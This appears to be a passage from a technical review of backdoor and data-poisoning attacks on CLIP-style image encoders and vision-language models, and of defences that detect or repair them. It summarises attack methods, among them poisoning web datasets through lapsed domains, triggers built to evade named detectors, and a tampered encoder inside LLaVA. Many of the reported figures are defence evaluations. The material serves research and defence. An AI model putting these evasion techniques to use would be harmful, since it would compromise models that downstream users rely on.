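Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image encoder on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million captioned web images. Their first attack aimed to make the model misclassify one photograph, chosen in advance, as a category of the attacker's choice, without using a trigger. They tested it with zero-shot classification, in which CLIP picks the class whose caption lies closest to the image. With 1,000 possible classes, the attack succeeded 40% of the time using three poisoned pairs. On another dataset of 15 million pairs, it succeeded 20% of the time using 15 poisoned pairs.

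A backdoor needs more poisoned pairs than an attack on a single picture because the trigger has to work on any picture. With 300 poisoned pairs, or 0.01% of the data, a checkerboard patch covering less than 1% of the image succeeded about 50% of the time. Two unrelated photographs normally had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in this model, but two with the patch had a similarity of 0.78, so the patch outweighed most of what the pictures showed.

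Carlini and Terzis also tested whether the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned pairs or on their share of the dataset. With 300 poisoned pairs, the backdoor stayed about equally strong as the dataset grew from 50,000 pairs to 3 million. With 75, it weakened once the dataset passed a million pairs. Larger encoders were easier to attack. The backdoor never worked in a model with 1 million parameters, sometimes worked with 5 million, and always worked with 30 million.

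Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023), in *CleanCLIP*, obtained much higher success rates on the same collection with the same type of image encoder. They reached 98.1% with 300 poisoned pairs and 95.3% with 75. They trained for 64 passes over the data in batches of 128, while Carlini and Terzis used 30 passes and batches of 1,024. The 50% figure is therefore not an upper limit, though neither paper isolates the cause of the difference.

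### Comparing poisoning rates

According to Carlini and Terzis, attacks that leave the labels correct usually poison about 1% of a supervised classifier's training data. Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% in their main image-only experiments. By comparison, an attack through captions would need to poison a share 50 to 100 times smaller.

Much of that gap comes from the size of the datasets. Saha and colleagues poisoned 0.5% of their dataset, or about 650 images, which is roughly twice the 300 pairs that Carlini and Terzis used. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the two attacks differ much less than their percentages do.

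The attacks also differ in what the attacker can alter. Carlini and Terzis wrote false captions, whereas the supervised and image-only attacks put the trigger on genuine pictures of the target. Bansal and colleagues tested a version closer to the latter, adding the trigger to 1,500 images whose captions already mentioned bananas and leaving the captions unchanged. It succeeded 83.6% of the time, compared with 99.9% for 1,500 false captions. The measurements differ too, since Saha and colleagues used a linear probe with 100 categories and the CLIP experiments used zero-shot classification with 1,000. The result with three pairs is even less comparable, because it concerns a single photograph that the attacker chose beforehand.

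### Can an attacker get the pairs into a dataset?

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes a cheap way to insert malicious images into web-scale datasets. For copyright, privacy and storage reasons, the maintainers of collections such as LAION-400M publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. The image at an address can change after the list is published. When a website's owner lets the domain name lapse, anyone can buy it and serve different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards.

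At 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, by spending $60 a year on lapsed domains. For $1,000, they could have controlled at least 0.05%. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so by the day of its release, domains that had hosted 0.1% of its images had lapsed and could be bought for less than $1,000 in total.

The researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served only error messages, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also searched two of the datasets for signs that someone had already poisoned them this way, and found none.

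An attacker who buys domains that host a dataset's images can change the images but not the captions, which are fixed in the dataset's list. Carlini and colleagues therefore chose image addresses whose captions already named the target, and simulated the attack on their own copy of the data. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, made CLIP misclassify a chosen photograph 60% of the time. Replacing the same number could make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion flag a chosen photograph as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

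This result makes the share of poisoned data look more important for attacks on a single photograph than the backdoor experiments did. Three poisoned pairs in 3 million and 1,000 in 400 million are similar proportions. But the two tests used different captions and networks, and the larger test did not determine the smallest number of images that would work.

The proposed remedy is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anything in the file changes. Six datasets, including LAION-400M and Conceptual Captions, have since published hashes of their images, and the researchers added an optional check to img2dataset, the most popular download tool. The check also rejects harmless images, because resizing or re-encoding a picture changes its hash. Of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their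 original hash. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes. Hashes also can't help with a picture that was already poisoned when the crawler found it.

### The same model in different uses

Researchers usually test a backdoor on the task they designed it for, but people use CLIP in many ways, such as feeding its image embeddings to a classifier or searching a photo library with typed queries. In *Beyond Native Success*, Xiang, Yang and Jiang (2026) built DIFE (Deployment-Interface Footprint Evaluation), an audit that measures how a backdoor behaves across such uses. They reproduced five published attacks, froze each poisoned model, and changed only how they used it.

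Three of the attacks gave nearly identical results: Carlini and Terzis's poisoning, BadEncoder, and BadCLIP, a 2024 attack with an optimised trigger. The trigger worked more than 99.9% of the time when a new classifier reused the image embeddings, and equally well in zero-shot classification. In image and text retrieval, the attacks' measured success on the same models was 0.0001.

The figure is likely low because these triggers are patterns in images, so no trigger is present when someone types a query and the stored pictures are clean. Comparing images with text alone can't explain the result, since zero-shot classification does that too. The numbers are also on different scales. Random guessing among this test's ten categories succeeds 10% of the time, while retrieval has to rank the target at the top of a pool of candidates.

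Xiang and colleagues combined encoders from clean and poisoned copies of a model and repeated the attack to find out which encoder carried the backdoor.

| Attack | Both encoders clean | Only image encoder poisoned | Only text encoder poisoned | Both poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Terzis | 9.9% | 99.99% | 9.9% | 100% |
| BadEncoder | 9.9% | 99.98% | 9.9% | 99.98% |
| BadCLIP | 9.9% | 99.93% | 9.9% | 99.94% |
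| BadTextTower | 0.1% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 99.1% |

In the first three attacks, success depends entirely on the image encoder. For Carlini and Terzis's method, this confirms that the backdoor is planted there, as they intended.

Xiang and colleagues built BadTextTower to fill a gap in the published attacks. It alters only the text encoder, so that adding a nonsense word to a query about cars makes it behave like a query about aeroplanes. The attacker must control the weights. In a test on ordinary captioned photographs, the trigger word raised the rate at which the target came first in a search by 52.5 percentage points. The attack's success rate on the image embeddings was 0.2%, so any test that used only those embeddings would have passed the model.

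A fifth attack, also called BadCLIP but from a different team, evades a different test. It needs both a trigger and a specially trained prompt. In plain zero-shot classification it succeeded 9.7% of the time, no better than chance, but it reached 100% in the classification set-up it was made for. A clean result on one task is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a buyer would have to test every output that the product uses. The swapping test also assumes that the tester knows the trigger and has a clean copy for comparison, conditions that someone inspecting a downloaded model usually doesn't meet.

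The audit mostly used CIFAR-10 and a single network design. All its models started from OpenAI's trained weights, so they saw poisoned pairs only late in training. The exact rates could differ for a model that saw them from the beginning.

### Retraining on images and captions separately

Bansal and colleagues reasoned that the backdoor is a false link between a trigger and a caption, and that training each encoder partly on its own kind of data should weaken it. Their defence, CleanCLIP, fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs with the loss

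$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term matches images with their captions as usual. The second matches each image with an altered copy of itself, and each caption with a reworded copy. The weights λ balance the two terms.

With 100,000 clean pairs, CleanCLIP cut the success rate of a patch backdoor from 99.9% to 10.5%, while zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 19.1% to 18.1%. Both terms of its loss were necessary, since fine-tuning with the first alone left the attack's success rate at 99.8%, and fine-tuning with the second alone removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy to 13.1%. The clean data also mattered. When Bansal and colleagues used the combined loss during the original training on poisoned pairs, the attack still succeeded 90.7% of the time. Matching altered copies lets an attacker plant a backdoor in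 image-only training, but it can help remove one if the data doesn't contain the trigger.

CleanCLIP also weakened a backdoor that researchers planted in a stronger model, OpenAI's CLIP, reducing its success rate from 94.6% to 17%. Accuracy ended at 57%, compared with 59.6% for the original model. In the smaller models, fine-tuning the image encoder on 50,000 labelled ImageNet photographs worked better than CleanCLIP, reducing backdoor success rates to nearly zero, but it turns a general encoder into a classifier for one set of categories.

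BadCLIP, a later attack, made this defence less effective. Its trigger is optimised to move an image's embedding close to the target's image and text embeddings, so poisoning presumably needs to change the model less, leaving less for clean fine-tuning to undo. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *GARD* that after CleanCLIP was applied, the attack still worked 77.5% of the time on a vision transformer and 20.0% on a ResNet-50.

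### Changing pre-training

Two other defences act before a backdoor can form. RoCLIP rematches images with captions during training, so a poisoned image isn't always paired with the caption the attacker gave it. According to Wang and colleagues, SafeCLIP sorts the pairs into likely safe and risky ones, applies the image-to-caption loss only to the safe set, and enlarges that set as training goes on. Both defences require control over the original training, so they can't help someone who downloads a finished encoder.

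Disturbing the pairs can also damage what the model learns from them. In one comparison in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), RoCLIP lowered the success rate of an attack called MM-Poison by 20.8 percentage points, but it also lowered performance on the clean task by 59.0 points. The paper's own filter reduced the attack's success rate by 19.8 points and clean performance by 0.5. The comparison covers only one attack and was run by the developers of a competing method, so it doesn't show how RoCLIP performs in general.

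### Filtering the pairs

In poisoned pairs like those of Carlini and Terzis, the caption doesn't describe the picture, so a filter can embed both with a trusted CLIP model and discard the worst matches. More recent attacks avoid this mismatch. *BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target. Its trigger resembles a small QR code, which looks natural on posters and packaging.

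*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) uses local density to find poisoned images. The method trains a CLIP model on the suspect data, compares each image's embedding with a random sample of other image and text embeddings, and scores how isolated the image is from its nearest neighbours in that sample. Triggered images resemble each other, but at a poisoning rate of 0.01% a random sample of a thousand pairs will usually contain none of them, so a poisoned image tends to look isolated.

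TraceGuard starts from the observation that a small set of poisoned pairs must repeat some association in order to influence training. It looks for traces of that repetition with existing image and text encoders, without training the model it protects. One of its six measurements asks whether pictures that look alike have captions that mean similar things. For pair *i*, with $N(i)$ as the ten pairs whose images are most similar to its own, the score is

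$$S(i) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \mathrm{sim}(t_i, t_j)$$

where *t* is the embedding of a caption. If a picture of a dog has the caption "banana", the captions of its neighbours will mostly be about dogs, and the score will be low. Other measurements count how often a phrase recurs in the whole collection, or test whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better. TraceGuard ranks all pairs in five ways and looks for those that come near the top of several rankings. It then sets the number to remove from the data, since a defender doesn't know how much poison there is.

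Li, Xiao and colleagues tested it on 19 attacks, some of which targeted chatbots that can read images. The table gives the share of poisoned pairs that each filter removed. Detect-CLIP appears to be the local-density method.

| Attack | Caption match | Detect-CLIP | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patch | 97.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| BadCLIP | 97.7% | 13.2% | 99.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 6.3% | 100% |
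| ToxicTextCLIP (poisoned captions) | 93.7% | 0% | 91.3% |
| Average of 19 attacks | 36.5% | 7.4% | 98.4% |
| Clean pairs removed, average | 4.6% | 3.8% | 5.4% |

The plain caption check caught the older attacks about as well as TraceGuard did, and it failed on those designed to keep captions plausible.

Removing most of the poisoned pairs doesn't always stop an attack. After training on data filtered by TraceGuard, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the 19 cases. But ToxicTextCLIP succeeded 94.0% of the time, slightly more often than without the filter, even though TraceGuard had removed 91.3% of its poisoned pairs. In a separate check, removing all of them reduced the success rate to 1.6%. These results are consistent with a small number of poisoned pairs being enough to plant a backdoor.

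In BadCLIP++, Liang and colleagues report 99.99% success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, and more than 99.9% under nineteen defences. Li, Xiao and colleagues tested TraceGuard against BadCLIP++ at four poisoning rates between zero and 5%, and it missed the poisoned pairs at all of them, so the 100% in the table holds only for heavier poisoning. The threat is still narrower than these success rates suggest, because 0.3% of LAION-400M would be more than a million images. Liang and colleagues also assume that the attacker controls the training itself, and parts of their method that make the backdoor survive fine-tuning depend on that control.

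Attackers who know how TraceGuard filters data can adapt to it. When one attack with a text trigger alternated between two phrasings of the target, TraceGuard removed 12.7% of the poison, down from 100%, and the backdoor worked 16.5% of the time. For BadCLIP++, changing both images and wording hid nearly all the poison but reduced the attack's success from 87.4% to 8.1%. TraceGuard also discarded 5% to 10% of the data in clean collections from a single source and 20% of the data in a clean mixture.

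### Repair without knowing the trigger

GARD repairs a finished model by attacking it first. It takes a clean image *x* and searches for a slight change δ that moves its embedding as far as possible:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\left[1 - \mathrm{sim}\big(f(x+\delta), f(x)\big)\right]$$

The limit ε lets each colour value change by at most 8 levels out of 255. A second search uses a visible 32×32-pixel patch instead. GARD then fine-tunes the model to map the altered images back to their original embeddings, while the usual CLIP loss keeps images aligned with text.

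The method works because a backdoor makes the encoder unusually sensitive in certain directions, and a search can find these directions without the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested this on BadCLIP, whose trigger is a small patch in the corner of the image. They optimised a larger patch in the centre without knowing the target, and it raised the probability of the attacker's category more than that of any of the other 999. For BadVision, which spreads a faint pattern over the whole image, only a faint change had this effect, not a patch. Each search covers only one kind of trigger, so when Wang and colleagues left out the patch search, BadCLIP still worked 99.8% of the time after the repair.

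The experiments compared GARD with ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP and two other recent methods, PAR and InverTune. PAR deliberately disturbs the model before restoring it, while InverTune tries to identify the target and reconstruct the trigger. The success rates below are for a vision transformer.

| Defence | BadNets patch | BadCLIP | BadVision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
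| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.1% | 89.6% | 38.1% |
| CleanCLIP | 31.5% | 77.5% | 18.4% |
| PAR | 41.2% | 19.6% | 11.8% |
| InverTune | 6.1% | 4.7% | 55.7% |
| GARD | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.6% |

GARD reduced the attack success rate to below 1% in all 12 combinations of six attacks and two types of encoder. Accuracy on clean images hardly changed for the transformer but fell by up to about six percentage points for the ResNet-50 on five of the six attacks. Wang and colleagues also designed two attacks to get around GARD, one by simulating the repair during poisoning and the other by hiding the sensitivity that GARD detects. The success rates of both were still below 1%. The six attacks did not include BadCLIP++, and CleanCLIP's history is a reason to wait for other teams to test GARD.

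GARD also needs enough clean data, and how much depends on the trigger. With 20,000 clean images, BadCLIP and BadVision each succeeded less than 1% of the time. With 1,000, BadCLIP still succeeded 14.6% of the time and BadVision 87.6%. A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect therefore can't use the BadCLIP result alone to judge whether a smaller set is enough.

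## Tampered encoders and how to detect them

A supplier of finished weights can train a trigger directly into an encoder and check that it works before publishing, whereas an attacker who only poisons training data can't be sure the encoder will learn the trigger. Users who download the encoder usually have no training data to inspect.

### BadEncoder

Jia, Liu and Gong published BadEncoder, the model for most later attacks of this kind, in 2022. The attacker starts with a clean encoder *f*, picks a category that users are likely to need, and computes a target embedding $z_t$ from pictures of it. Further training turns *f* into a tampered encoder *f′* with two goals. Images with the trigger should land near $z_t$, and clean images should keep the embeddings that *f* gave them. Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, combine the two goals in one loss. With a fixed trigger *e*, it is

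$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, z_t\big)\right] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)\right]$$

where $x \oplus e$ is the image with the trigger added, *s* is cosine similarity, and λ sets how much weight clean behaviour gets. The second term keeps the encoder's scores on ordinary benchmarks close to their old values.

The attacker never modifies the classifier. When a user trains one on clean, correctly labelled photographs, it learns to label embeddings near $z_t$ as, say, "stop sign", and then gives that label to a picture of anything else that contains the trigger. One encoder can mislead many users' classifiers, but only if their tasks include a category near the target, so the attacker has to guess which categories users will include.

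Later groups have rerun BadEncoder on several downstream tasks. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the attack succeeded on 99.5% of triggered images when the task was reading house numbers. The success rate was 84.1% on ImageNet-100 in *DEFUSE* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2026) and 92.6% on classifying faces by race in *FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026). In the face test, accuracy on clean images was 74.3% with the tampered encoder and 76.3% with the untampered one, a difference that a user who had never seen the original would hardly notice.

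BadEncoder has two weaknesses that a defender can use. Its trigger is a visible patch, and the embeddings of triggered images form a separate cluster. A successor called DRUPE spreads those embeddings among the clean ones.

### Fainter triggers and face encoders

DSBA addresses both weaknesses. A second network generates a different trigger for each image, typically changing each colour value by at most 8 levels out of 255. The attacker alternates between training this generator and training the encoder, with an extra loss that makes the triggered embeddings follow the same distribution as the clean ones. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, triggered images scored 0.99 against their originals, compared with 0.82 for BadEncoder.

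Across nine combinations of pre-training and downstream data, DSBA succeeded on 93.1% to 99.7% of triggered images, and accuracy on clean images stayed within three points of the original. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual embeddings, was about 97% accurate on BadEncoder but only 48% accurate on DSBA, no better than chance. The experiments used datasets of small images, so they don't show how faint a trigger could be in a full-sized photograph.

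FIDA attacks face encoders using triggers that look like ordinary features, such as darkened eyebrows, red lips, glasses or a beard. In most backdoored encoders, the trigger dominates the embedding, so adding noise to a triggered image barely changes its embedding. A popular kind of detector looks for this stability. To evade such detectors, FIDA adds a loss term that pushes apart the embeddings of a triggered face with and without noise.

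Without this term, SymND, a noise-based detector designed for face encoders, cut the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 1.2%. With the term, the rate stayed at 99.8%. Across tasks that classified race, emotion and age, FIDA succeeded on 97.5% to 99.9% of triggered faces. It also worked in face search, which uses no classifier. The attacker's target group appeared in the top five results for 93.5% of triggered queries, compared with 48.7% for the clean encoder. Strong blur and JPEG compression weakened the attack considerably. Chen and colleagues did not test real make-up or measure how often people's own glasses or eyebrows would set off the backdoor by accident.

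### A tampered encoder inside a vision-language model

BadVision (2025) extends the attack to models that answer questions about pictures. In LLaVA-1.5, an open model of this kind, a CLIP image encoder turns the picture into vectors and a separate language model writes the answer. BadVision alters only the encoder. When a model with the altered encoder captioned triggered photographs, 99% of the captions contained the attacker's chosen concept.

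The language model was clean, but it receives the picture only through the encoder's output, so it writes a fluent description of the wrong scene. A developer could therefore inspect the language model thoroughly and still ship a product with a backdoor.

### Why encoders are harder to inspect than classifiers

A classifier has a limited number of classes that an attacker could target, so Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each one in turn. An encoder outputs a vector of hundreds of numbers instead of a class, and the attacker's target could be anywhere in that vector space.

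A defender could add a classifier to the encoder and scan the classifier instead, but the backdoor will cause a wrong label only if the classifier has a category near the target. Someone checking an encoder before release can't know what tasks its users will choose. Even a scan of the right classifier may miss the backdoor. DSBA, for example, stayed below Neural Cleanse's alarm level on every downstream task that Wang and colleagues tried.

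Some detectors check the whole encoder once, before anyone uses it. Others check each incoming image, which adds work to every query and makes false alarms a recurring problem.

### Searching for the trigger

DECREE (2023) checks an encoder as a whole for a backdoor. It searches for the smallest pattern that, when pasted onto many unrelated images, gives them nearly the same embedding. A backdoored encoder responds to a small trigger, while a clean one should need a large pattern because the rest of each image still affects the embedding. DECREE flags the encoder if the pattern it finds is less than 10% of the maximum possible size.

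This assumes that the trigger is small and the same in every image. DSBA's triggers differ from image to image, and its encoders scored 0.15 or more. FIDA's encoder scored 0.11, just above the cut-off. A slightly higher cut-off would have caught it but might also have flagged clean encoders.

In *Assimilation Matters*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed a similar search that works on the text encoders of CLIP-type models, where the trigger is a word or phrase. Text comes in separate tokens, so a search can't adjust a word gradually as it can a pixel. Their method, AMDET, instead inserts a vector near the start of a prompt and optimises that vector. In a backdoored text encoder, the trigger attracts most of the attention and the vectors for all the tokens in the prompt become very similar, and AMDET looks for this side effect.

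AMDET was tested on 3,600 clean and backdoored models and reached an F1 score of 89.9%. This score combines the share of backdoored models caught with the share of alarms that were correct. A scan takes about five minutes on one graphics card. The search also found vectors in OpenAI's original CLIP that act like triggers although nobody planted them. AMDET filters these out in a separate step that examines how the loss changes around each vector it finds. Searches for image triggers may face the same problem, since a clean encoder can also overreact to some patterns.

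Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) showed in *Poison-then-Hide* that a backdoor can stay dormant until a user fine-tunes the encoder on clean data. The fine-tuned model therefore needs its own test, even if the encoder passed inspection at download.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

A tampered encoder gives an image containing the trigger an embedding that doesn't match its content. For example, a picture of a dog may get the embedding of a banana. DeDe (2025) detects this by training a decoder to reconstruct the hidden parts of an image from the visible parts and the suspect encoder's embedding. If the embedding doesn't match the image, the decoder should reconstruct those parts badly, so DeDe flags images with a large reconstruction error.

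DeDe's results vary widely between studies. Huang and colleagues found that it caught 89% of BadEncoder's triggered images but only 7% of BadVision's. In the FIDA experiments, it caught 4,557 of 4,558 triggered faces but also flagged 4,538 of 4,741 clean ones. With a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it caught 31% of the triggered faces.

DEFUSE replaces the decoder with a pre-trained image generator, fine-tuned to draw a picture from an embedding. An embedding doesn't preserve enough detail to recover the original pixels, so DEFUSE compares meaning instead. It computes

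$$s(x) = \cos\big(\phi(x),\; \phi(g(f(x)))\big)$$

where *f* is the suspect encoder, *g* the generator and φ a trusted encoder, DINOv2. A low score means that the generated picture shows something different from the original. On BadEncoder, comparing pixels ranked a triggered image as more suspicious than a clean one 69% of the time, and comparing DINOv2 embeddings did so 93% of the time.

Chen and colleagues tested all three methods on seven attacks. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5 in this test.

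| Attack | DECREE | DeDe | DEFUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch on one category | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| CTRL | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.84 |
| BLTO | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Poisoned captions | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| BadEncoder | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| DRUPE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| BadCLIP | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.90 |

They attribute DeDe's poor results to image size, since its developers used 64×64-pixel images and this test used 224×224. DECREE was not built to sort individual images, so the results in its column come from a harsh test.

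DEFUSE did much worse when triggers were rare. When 1% of the images had triggers and DEFUSE could discard up to 10%, it filtered out the caption attack effectively but not the others. An attacker who knows about DEFUSE can also add noise designed to make the generated picture match. This lowered DEFUSE's ranking score from nearly perfect to 0.78, and adding random noise before the check raised it to 0.90.

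### Masking the image step by step

BackdoorIDS detects triggered images without clean data or a second encoder. It divides an image into 256 squares, hides them one by one in random order, and records the embedding at each step until three quarters are hidden. A clean image's embedding changes gradually. A triggered image's embedding hardly changes at first, because the trigger determines it, then jumps once the hidden squares cover enough of the trigger to deactivate it.

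To detect the jump, the method measures the average distance $\tilde{P}$ between the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant *s*. A clustering algorithm then groups embeddings that lie within $s\tilde{P}$ of each other, and the method raises an alarm if there is more than one group. For example, if *s* is 50 and the early embeddings of a clean image differ by 0.01, the radius $s\tilde{P}$ is 0.5, which is large enough to keep embeddings with ordinary drift in one group. If the early embeddings of a triggered image differ by only 0.0005, the radius shrinks to 0.025, and the later jump splits the embeddings into two groups.

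Across five combinations of attack and encoder, BackdoorIDS caught 83% to 97% of triggered images. Not all the images it missed set off the backdoor. With DRUPE, for example, only 49% did.

False alarms are a bigger problem, because the method flags 17% to 28% of clean images. In the BadEncoder test, 5% of the images carried the trigger, so at the measured rates, 1,000 images would produce about 48 correct alarms and 165 false ones. If one image in 10,000 carried a trigger, a million images would produce 96 correct alarms and about 174,000 false ones. Raising *s* reduces false alarms but makes the method miss more triggers, and Huang and colleagues chose by experiment different values for small encoders and for CLIP. Heavy JPEG compression also made the method useless for one CLIP model.

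FIDA may be hard for BackdoorIDS to detect, because BackdoorIDS relies on triggered embeddings being unusually stable and FIDA's training is meant to reduce their stability under noise. But BackdoorIDS uses masking rather than noise, so the outcome is hard to predict. Neither paper tested BackdoorIDS against FIDA.

### Disagreement between encoders

The Platonic defence, mentioned earlier for poisoned data, flags an image when the suspect encoder's embedding doesn't fit those of trusted encoders. It is named after the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a conjecture that large encoders converge on a shared representation of reality.

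Embeddings from different encoders have different lengths and axes, so nobody can compare them directly. Chen and colleagues train a small set of networks to translate the suspect embedding $z^s$ and the *K* reference embeddings $z^{r_1}, \dots, z^{r_K}$ into vectors of the same length. A transformer then updates these vectors together, and the score depends on how well they line up:

$$-E = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(h^s, h^{r_k}\big) + \beta$$

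Here *h* stands for the processed vectors, and α and β are learned during training. The energy *E* is low when the encoders agree. Training uses only clean images. A matched example contains every encoder's embedding of the same image, and a mismatched example mixes embeddings of different images. The network learns to give matched examples low energy and mismatched examples high energy.

#### The mutual-information bound

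Chen and colleagues support the method with a proof about an ideal score. Write *S* for the suspect embedding and *R* for the references together. The ideal energy is $E^{*} = -\log p(S \mid R)$, which is high when the suspect embedding is unlikely given what the references show. (Adding a term that depends only on *R* makes no difference to the argument.)

For matched embeddings, the average of this energy is the conditional entropy $H(S \mid R)$, the uncertainty about *S* that remains once *R* is known. For randomly re-paired embeddings, the average is $H(S)$ plus a penalty for predicting *S* from the wrong photograph. The difference is

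$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E^{*}] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E^{*}] = I(S;R) + \mathbb{E}_R\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_S \,\|\, P_{S\mid R}\big)\right] \geq I(S;R)$$

The mutual information $I(S;R) = H(S) - H(S \mid R)$ measures how much knowing the references reduces uncertainty about the suspect embedding. The second term is the penalty, which is never negative. For example, if each embedding were a single normally distributed number and the two encoders' numbers had a correlation of 0.9, the mutual information would be 0.83 and the actual gap 4.26. With no correlation, both would be zero and the method would have nothing to detect.

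The proof is sound, but it concerns randomly re-paired embeddings of clean images, whereas an attacker chooses the target embedding for a triggered image. Moving a husky image's embedding to "wolf" creates a much smaller mismatch than moving it to "banana", and the bound doesn't cover either case. The bound also holds only for the ideal energy, which the trained network approximates.

A second result extends the guarantee from averages to single images. If the gap is γ and the scores scatter around their averages with a spread of κ, a threshold halfway between the averages misclassifies at most $\exp(-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2)$ of each group. When γ is six times κ, that is 1.1%. The paper notes that any score with fixed limits satisfies the condition, with κ equal to half the range. But the gap can't be larger than the range, 2κ, so with this κ the bound is never below $\exp(-1/2)$, or 61%. The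 bound is useful only if the scores are known to be much less scattered than this.

#### Detection and repair

The measurements are better evidence for the method than the bound is. Chen and colleagues planted seven backdoors in a DINO vision transformer, with DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 as references. On average, a triggered image had a higher energy than a clean one 94% of the time, and the weakest results were 84%. The average was 95% for two attacks on CLIP. At least one older detector beat the method in each group, but none did well in both, which matters to a user who doesn't know what kind of attack to expect.

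A second version of the network repairs embeddings instead of flagging them. It moves the suspect embedding step by step towards one that fits the references. Repair cut the average success rate of the seven attacks from 99.2% to 3.4%. Accuracy on triggered images rose from 0.6% to 66.5%, and accuracy on clean images stayed at about 77%. Noisy alignment was the hardest attack to remove, still succeeding 18% of the time after repair.

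A user who trusts DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 enough to use them for the repair could simply use them instead of the suspect encoder. The defence makes most sense when the suspect encoder has something they lack, such as training on medical scans. But an encoder like that probably shares less information with general-purpose references, which would make disagreement harder to interpret. The tests used ordinary photographs, so they don't show how well the defence works for specialised encoders.

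### Are the reference encoders independent?

DEFUSE depends on one trusted encoder and the Platonic defence on several. Chen and colleagues tested what happens when trusted encoders are themselves compromised by corrupting four reference encoders (DINOv2, SigLIP 2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec) in every combination. The table gives the attack's success rate after repair.

| References corrupted | SigLIP 2 still clean | SigLIP 2 among the corrupted |
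|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| One | 0% | 25.7% |
| Two | 0% to 0.5% | 46.2% to 78.2% |
| Three | 3.9% | 67.9% to 96.0% |
| All four | – | 100% |

The repair stopped nearly every attack when SigLIP 2 was the only clean reference, but let a quarter through when SigLIP 2 was the only corrupted one. The network evidently relies on that encoder more than on the others instead of following the majority, so adding references may improve protection less than expected.

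Whether shared training data matters depends on how the attacker inserted the backdoor. If a supplier altered one encoder's weights, the trigger exists only in that encoder and in any models derived from it. Reference encoders from other suppliers won't respond to it, even if they were trained on the same photographs. The researchers planted all the backdoors in the main tests this way, by further training a finished model.

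Poisoned web data can reach several encoders at once, but differences in training method offer some protection. A false caption can teach SigLIP 2 to associate a trigger with "banana", but it can't affect DINOv2, which learns from images alone. This protection is limited because the repair depends most on SigLIP 2 as a reference. A trigger placed consistently on pictures of one category needs no captions and could in principle affect both encoders.

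Some triggers could defeat the comparison even if the encoders share no poisoned data. BLTO's trigger also works on clean encoders, so the reference encoders may make the same error as the suspect one.

It is also unclear why the encoders agree. Chen and colleagues found almost no agreement between untrained networks of the same designs, so the agreement comes from training. They attribute it to a common reality behind the images, but overlapping collections of web photographs could produce some of it too. To separate these explanations, researchers could train encoders of different types on one poisoned collection and on separate ones, then check whether they still disagree about triggered images, but the Platonic defence has not yet been tested this way.

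## Adversarial images made from a shared encoder

Unlike backdoors, which require tampering with an encoder or its training data, adversarial examples require the attacker to change only the image. Early hopes that SSL would help against adversarial examples came largely from experiments that mixed self-supervision with labels. Developers have since released many encoders with the same network design but different training methods, so researchers can compare them directly.

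### Self-supervised and supervised encoders under attack

Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, ran 34 attacks on each of seven SSL encoders and one supervised encoder, all ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. Eighteen of the attacks compute a separate change for every image, and the other 16 are universal, meaning they add one fixed pattern to all images.

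The last two columns of the table show one attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the model's error, without changing any colour value by more than a set limit. The limits here are presumably on the 0–255 colour scale.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Average under 34 attacks | PGD, limit 0.25 | PGD, limit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
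| MoCo v3 | 74.6% | 40.5% | 42.4% | 1.1% |
| BYOL | 74.6% | 38.9% | 39.6% | 0.7% |
| VICReg | 71.3% | 37.0% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.2% | 36.5% | 42.4% | 1.5% |
| Supervised | 76.1% | 34.5% | 35.3% | 0.4% |
| DINO | 75.3% | 34.2% | 25.7% | 0.2% |
| SwAV | 75.3% | 32.6% | 26.5% | 0.2% |
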